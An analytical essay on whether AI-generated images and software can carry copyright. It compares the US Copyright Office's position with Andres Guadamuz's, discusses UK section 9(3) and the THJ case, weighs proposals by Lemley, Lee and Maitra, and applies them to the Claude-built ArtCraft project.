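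According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Beijing court in *Li v Liu* relied on both Li's choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments. The case is therefore weaker support than Guadamuz suggests for the view that complex prompts alone are enough for copyright. The Office also notes that the ruling does not set a precedent in China. The two countries still seem to disagree, because the court treated choosing and refining prompts as personal expression, while the Office treats it as supplying ideas. In a comment on Guadamuz's post, a reader from China objected that even "mountains of prompts" convey only ideas.

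Guadamuz describes three other Chinese decisions. In the most recent, from late 2024, an artist used Midjourney and Photoshop to make a picture of a red heart reflected in water. The court recognised copyright in the picture but limited it to the two-dimensional image, because the defendants' three-dimensional version was not a direct reproduction.

Guadamuz uses a UK case about financial charts to show how little creativity might be enough. Andrew Mitchell had written a program that displays market data for options traders, and the trial judge found that its charts had copyright because making them took skill and labour. In *THJ v Sheridan*, Lord Justice Arnold (2023) held that this was the wrong test. A work has to be its "author's own intellectual creation", which means that the author made free and creative choices and gave the work a personal touch. This test is harder to meet than skill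 and labour, but even a simple portrait photograph can meet it.

The charts passed as well, and Wolters Kluwer's *UK Court of Appeal rules on copyright in GUIs* lists the choices that Arnold counted. Mitchell had taken components from a library, but he decided where to put them, which commands to include, and which fonts and colours to use. Arnold found the creativity low and the protection "correspondingly narrow", so that only a close copy would infringe. Wolters Kluwer's *Lidl v Tesco* describes how the Court of Appeal used the same principle in a dispute between the two supermarkets. Lidl's logo background was original, but Tesco did not infringe because its signs had a different shade of blue and different spacing between the circle and the square.

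*THJ* supports Guadamuz's argument in one respect. If weak originality brings only weak protection, courts can set a low bar without giving someone who contributes a little to an AI picture much power over other people's pictures. But the case is less helpful to him on the question of authorship. Sheridan's side had argued that any creativity in a chart came from the user, who picked the option and the time period. The trial judge found that the images were mainly the result of algorithms by Mitchell, who had designed the software, and by the time of the appeal nobody disputed that Mitchell was the author if the charts were original. The comparison with an image generator is imperfect, since Mitchell had designed the layout that appeared in every chart, whereas Midjourney's developers do not compose users' pictures. Still, *THJ* concerns a software designer's choices and offers little guidance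 on prompts.

### Applying the two standards

Neither the Office nor Guadamuz has ruled on the cases below, so the answers are inferences from what each has written.

A one-line prompt is not enough human input by the Copyright Office's standard or by Guadamuz's. The picture of a thinking llama in his blog post would have no copyright in the United States, and he would not expect it to. The text of the post would still be protected because he wrote it, but anyone could copy the picture.

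The two standards differ on a long series of refined prompts. Suppose a user spends a week describing a llama's posture, the position of the sun and the pattern on its blanket, and correcting each result with another prompt, but never edits the image. The Office would refuse to register the picture, at least if the system worked like those it examined for its 2025 report. Under Guadamuz's threshold, the user would have a good claim if the prompts were complex and not just numerous. He does not explain what makes a prompt complex. Complexity could mean the length, the number of revisions, or how many of the requested details appear in the picture. The last would be the best measure, because it is the only one that measures what the user contributed to the image.

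An edited composite should meet both the Office's standard and Guadamuz's. If the user generates a dozen llamas, cuts out the best parts, arranges them in a landscape and repaints the faces by hand, the Office would probably register the arrangement and the repainting, and the user would have to disclaim the rest. Guadamuz also counts editing and selection, but he writes about protecting "the work", while the Office would protect only the human contribution. This difference may matter less in practice than it seems, because under *THJ* the whole composite might have copyright in Britain, but only against close copies. A person who borrowed a single untouched llama would probably be safe in both Britain and the US.

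Guadamuz never says how much human input is enough. He comes closest in a reply to a reader, where he guesses that an AI work good enough to sell may have had quite a lot of human intervention. That is a poor guide, because copyright does not depend on quality and better generators can make attractive pictures from short prompts. The Office has no fixed measure either, and Ladhani still described the question as open in July 2026. She proposes that examiners look in turn at the nature, extent and perceptibility of the human contribution. Japan's official guidelines are closer to Guadamuz's view. Their relevant factors include the amount and content of the prompts, the number of attempts, selection and later human changes.

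### The case for a strict rule

Newhoff would not want the Office to go as far as Guadamuz does. In *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, on The Illusion of More, he writes that adopting a machine's output is roughly like claiming copyright in a work one found. He also thinks it would be unacceptable to protect all generated material by default while "AI slop" floods the market and weakens copyright's incentives for human authors. The Authors Guild made a similar argument to the Office and warned that AI works with full protection could decimate the "creative middle class".

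The Office largely agreed. It pointed out that AI companies already have patents, trade secrets and copyright in their software, and have grown quickly without copyright in their systems' output. Guadamuz worries less about a flood of AI works, and expects a "world of creative abundance" in which many of them have no copyright and most people do not mind.

The worry about incentives is a good reason to deny protection to material that takes almost no effort to make. It is a weaker reason to deny it to people who spend a week refining one picture, because there are far fewer of them and their work isn't what floods the market. Newhoff and the Office have to rely on the argument about control to deny them protection, and that argument weakens as image generators follow instructions more closely.

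## AI-written software and the case for changing the authorship rule

In his February 2025 TechnoLlama post, Guadamuz thought it "very unlikely" that authorship would become a more important legal issue. His main reason was that the heaviest users of AI did not want copyright. Most people who had become very good at AI art seemed as uninterested in copyright as he was. Commercial users had a reason to keep quiet about using AI, since admitting it could bring a backlash on social media. He also asked why there were not more lawsuits over authorship if AI was as popular as he suspected.

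Guadamuz knew that friends used AI for coding, but he listed it alongside writing emails and making memes. A reader pointed out a weakness in the comments, using the example of a famous artist who licenses a picture to a buyer who then learns that AI made it and sues for a refund. Guadamuz guessed that a court would have to decide whether the picture had copyright. Hobbyists can ignore that question, but it matters to businesses that sell licences, including much of the software industry.

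### The October argument

Guadamuz had changed his mind by 31 October 2026. In *AI has no copyright?* (2026), he called authorship a "very important legal question once again" because of software and vibe coding, where a person describes a program in plain language and an AI system writes the code.

Guadamuz still thought that many artists did not care about copyright, because they wanted attention, and some even let others reuse their characters and tools. He was annoyed by a new kind of heckler who threatens to copy popular AI works, claiming that they have no copyright. One target was a viral video by an AI artist called Antrofrog, about a character who fixes problems with an umbrella. Guadamuz bet that many such characters did have copyright, because artists had created them by traditional methods and then animated them with AI. The Copyright Office would probably agree where the artist's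 own drawing is still visible, as it was in *Rose Enigma*.

For software, Guadamuz relies on numbers, though he admits that precise ones are hard to get. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating 20 to 30 per cent of the code in the company's repositories, according to a CNBC report he links. Google reported in 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 25 per cent in 2024. Greg Brockman of OpenAI put his company's share at roughly 80 per cent. A newsletter from DX, which measures developers' productivity, estimated that AI writes about half of new code.

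Guadamuz also cites a New Relic survey, in which two thirds of technology leaders said they used AI to generate or rework a significant amount of code, and a study in which 92.6 per cent of developers used an AI coding assistant at least monthly. Both figures count the people who use AI rather than the share of code it writes, and Guadamuz notes that an assistant may only help a developer write code. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI sell AI coding tools, so they have a reason to advertise high numbers.

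None of the figures measures human authorship, which copyright depends on. A company may count a line as AI-generated even if an engineer planned the function around it, rejected two earlier versions and edited the third. That line could belong to an AI-assisted work in which the engineer has some copyright.

Guadamuz writes that if the popular view is right and AI output has no copyright, one of the world's most profitable industries is "now in the public domain". This exaggerates even if the popular view is right, because the figures mostly concern new code, and older code written by people keeps its copyright. But he is right that a lot of money depends on the answer, since licences, company valuations, mergers and funding rounds rely on software copyright. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are already adapting by documenting what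 their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets.

Guadamuz argues that either large amounts of software will have no copyright or the law will change to accommodate AI. But he adds that perhaps nothing needs to change, because the legal tools already exist. He also repeats his 2025 point that the popular view comes largely from American cases.

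### Lemley, Lee and the December post

Five weeks later, Guadamuz sounded more pessimistic. In *The future of the creative industries and AI* (2026), he wrote that if developers keep relying on AI, as he assumes they will, lawmakers must change the authorship rules for software or "live in a world in which no software has copyright". He had been reading Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, and tended to agree with him, leaving infringement aside.

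Lemley thinks that AI-written code is uncopyrightable wherever it comes from. His abstract, which Legal Theory Blog's *Lemley on the End of Software Copyright* (2026) reproduces, goes through the possibilities:

- The tool may reproduce someone's proprietary code from its training data. The law then denies the user protection even for original code that is intermingled with the infringing code.
- The tool may reproduce open-source code. Under most open-source licences, Lemley says, the user has then agreed to let others copy the new program too, even if the user did not know the code was there.
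- The tool may write new code, which has no copyright because AI generated it.

The argument about proprietary code works only when the tool has copied something protected. The argument about open source is weaker, because a duty to share a program does not abolish its copyright, and open-source licences need copyright to bind anyone. Many popular ones, such as the MIT licence, also let users keep their own additions private. So Lemley's conclusion depends mostly on new code, where the Copyright Office would agree with him if the developer had contributed only prompts. Asay, in *Artificial Code*, makes the more careful claim that "much" AI-generated software is ineligible for copyright under US law, which allows for protection when developers contribute more.

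Lemley thinks software companies may find ways to cope and may persuade Congress to change the law. He does not predict the end of the software industry, or even of proprietary software.

Guadamuz's agreement with Lemley is partly consistent with his October doubts. He has long accepted that purely AI-generated works mostly lack copyright, and he words Lemley's claim more cautiously than Lemley does, writing that new AI-generated code "may" have no owner. But his own threshold for copyright does not imply that *no* software would have it. A developer who writes detailed specifications, chooses among the results and rewrites parts of them has done what Guadamuz thinks can earn copyright in a picture, and he does not explain why code should be different. He may be anticipating AI agents that can build a whole program from a short request, which would leave the person who made the request with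 little claim to copyright.

In the same post, Guadamuz imagines cafés playing AI music to avoid paying royalties, which might not work in Britain. According to the UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*, published in March 2026, copyright in a sound recording does not require human creativity and covers AI-generated recordings. The café might owe nothing to a songwriter but still need permission from whoever produced the recording.

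Edward Lee, the professor who supported Allen in court, argues in *Vibe Coding Authorship* (2026) that prompting can make someone an author of software. He says courts should apply their existing rule on selection and arrangement. A person who uses prompts to decide how a program's modules fit together, or how its screens look, would be an author of that structure or display. The protection would be thin, stopping only near-identical copies. If it proved too thin, Lee wants Congress to consider a limited new right for vibe-coded programs, separate from copyright. He thinks his approach would also give companies a reason to keep employing human creators instead of automating everything.

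The Copyright Office has already accepted a similar argument for a picture, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which Invoke's chief executive built up region by region. A developer who requests one module at a time, discards some and decides how the rest connect is doing something comparable, unlike someone who asks for a photo editor and accepts the result. Under the 1992 case *Computer Associates v. Altai*, American courts also refuse to protect program structure dictated by efficiency, so copyright might not cover part of even a careful developer's arrangement.

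Lee's blog post *Have businesses, AI engineers finally stopped boasting about their 100% vibe coded* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) describes engineers and companies boasting that AI wrote every line of their programs. These boasts can hurt developers' own case, because a company that later sues over such a program may have to explain them.

Thin protection may also be worth little against a competitor with the same tools, who doesn't need a near-identical copy if an AI system can cheaply produce different code that does the same job. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* describes how developers used AI to rewrite an open-source project and released the result under a different licence, and argues that anyone could now do this to any open-source code.

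In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Maitra on Code Without Copyright*, 2026), Sonali Maitra, also at Stanford, proposes that Congress remove computer programs from copyright, which has expressly covered them since 1980. For a limited time, owners of existing software copyrights could demand payment from people who used their code but could not forbid the use, an arrangement lawyers call a liability rule. She argues that exclusive rights were never people's motivation for developing software, and that open source would survive.

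Her best argument against both Lee and the Office is that in practice it is very hard to tell which lines of a modern program have a human author. An examiner can watch a time-lapse of someone editing a picture, but a large program may mix human and AI contributions in thousands of places, and its owner has a strong incentive to remember mainly the human ones. Lee's approach partly avoids this difficulty, because a court would look at who designed the structure rather than who typed each line.

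### Section 9(3) and the third option

In December Guadamuz also offered a "third option" to readers "familiar with my writing". He did not explain it, but linked to a paper that appears to be his 2017 article on originality in AI-generated works. Since he calls himself an "outspoken fan" of section 9(3), the UK's rule on computer-generated works, he presumably means that rule or something like it. Britain would need no new law for this option, which fits his suggestion in October that the tools already exist. In the United States, however, Congress would have to adopt it, so there the third option would itself be a change to the authorship rules.

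Section 9(3) of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* defines the author of a computer-generated work as the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The rule applies to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, and UK law treats computer programs as literary works. The copyright lasts 50 years from creation. Ministers told Parliament in the 1980s that the rule would encourage investment in artificial intelligence, and they had things like weather maps and statistical data in mind.

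The UK government thinks the author of a general-purpose AI system's output will usually be the person who typed the prompt. This reading is sensible but not certain. Guadamuz wrote in February 2025 that nobody had tested section 9(3) in court. However, Authors Alliance's *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works* (2025) describes one ruling, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, about the images that a video game generates during play. The High Court held that the programmer was the author because he had written the code and designed the rules that produced the images, while the player had only caused them to appear.

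An AI company's users are not much like that player, although the company could argue that they are. The programmer in *Nova* had settled what the game could show, but a company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't know that a particular user will want a payroll program. The user decides that the program should exist and what it should do.

Guadamuz accepts that naming an author does not make a work original. He likes section 9(3) because it solves the authorship problem and lets courts consider originality case by case. But the work must still pass the originality test from *THJ*, which depends on an author's creative choices, and section 9(3) covers only works with no human author. A person who made enough creative choices to pass the test looks like an ordinary author and doesn't need section 9(3). If nobody made those choices, section 9(3) provides an author for something that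 may have no copyright.

The government acknowledges this contradiction but doubts that a court would hold that the section can never apply, since Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. When Parliament passed the Act, English courts judged originality by skill and labour, which was easier to reconcile with a machine-made work. A judge could apply the section by asking only whether the work would be original if a person had made it. Guadamuz instead thinks originality "would appear to necessitate some sort of human intervention". On that reading, section 9(3) adds much less to ordinary copyright than his enthusiasm for it suggests.

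Guadamuz also expected the government to remove section 9(3). It already favoured doing so in February 2025, and he guessed in a comment that it was trying to appease artists, because it also wanted to let AI companies train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. That guess looks weaker now, because by March 2026 the government no longer preferred the opt-out plan but still proposed to remove the section.

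The government justifies repeal by saying it found minimal evidence that anyone uses the protection. Among people who answered the relevant questions in its online survey, 78 per cent opposed keeping the protection, and OpenAI said removal would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in outputs. However, 41 per cent of those who answered a question about their own organisation expected removal to harm it. The consultation closed in February 2025, before most of the figures that changed Guadamuz's mind, and the government's chapter does not discuss AI-written code. The government therefore has good reason to look again before repealing the section, though not necessarily to keep it.

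The section appears to remain in the Act. The official text still contained it in June 2026. In October, the committee chair Caroline Dinenage complained in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026) that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright.

### ArtCraft under the two rules

ArtCraft is a free, open-source set of programs that recreates seven of Adobe's creative applications, including Photoshop. Guadamuz (2026) writes in *Recreating Adobe* that the developer Brandon Thomas reportedly built it with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model released just over two weeks before the post. The project describes the programs as clean-room reimplementations, meaning that Thomas worked from public specifications and observed how Adobe's software behaves, without copying its code. PhotoCraft, for instance, uses Adobe's published description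 of the PSD file format. Guadamuz warns that nobody outside the project yet knows how much of the code Claude generated, how closely Thomas directed it, or whether the clean-room claim would survive scrutiny. He does not say whether Thomas has copyright in the result, so the answers below are inferences.

In the United States, Thomas would own any code he wrote himself. If he only told Claude to recreate each program and reported the bugs, the Copyright Office would probably treat the rest as purely AI-generated and require him to disclaim it. His claim would be stronger if he planned the architecture, assigned the modules and revised what came back. Under Lee's theory, he would then have a thin copyright in that structure. But the theory is awkward to apply to ArtCraft, because selection and arrangement must originate with the person who claims them, and a faithful recreation takes many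 of its features from Adobe. The file format also leaves him little choice.

Lemley's point about copied code could reduce Thomas's claim further. When Guadamuz asked Claude about its abilities, the answer included a warning that Claude cannot always tell whether its code resembles code from its training data. Adobe keeps its current source code secret, so any copied code is more likely to come from an open-source image editor.

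In the UK, Thomas could claim ordinary copyright if the code reflects his own creative choices, and *THJ* suggests that fairly modest choices would be enough. If they weren't, he could rely on section 9(3). He is a better candidate than Anthropic for the person who made the necessary arrangements, since he chose the project and directed the work. He would still have to show originality, and a court might find little of it in code meant to behave like Photoshop. Thomas therefore has a better chance in Britain, mainly because he has this second argument, though it may not succeed.

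The answer also affects ArtCraft's users. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that nobody can license code that has no copyright. This matters little to a developer who only wants people to use the program freely. But a copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, and a developer can't enforce that condition on uncopyrighted code. Adobe could take the uncopyrighted parts of ArtCraft, improve them and sell them in a closed product.
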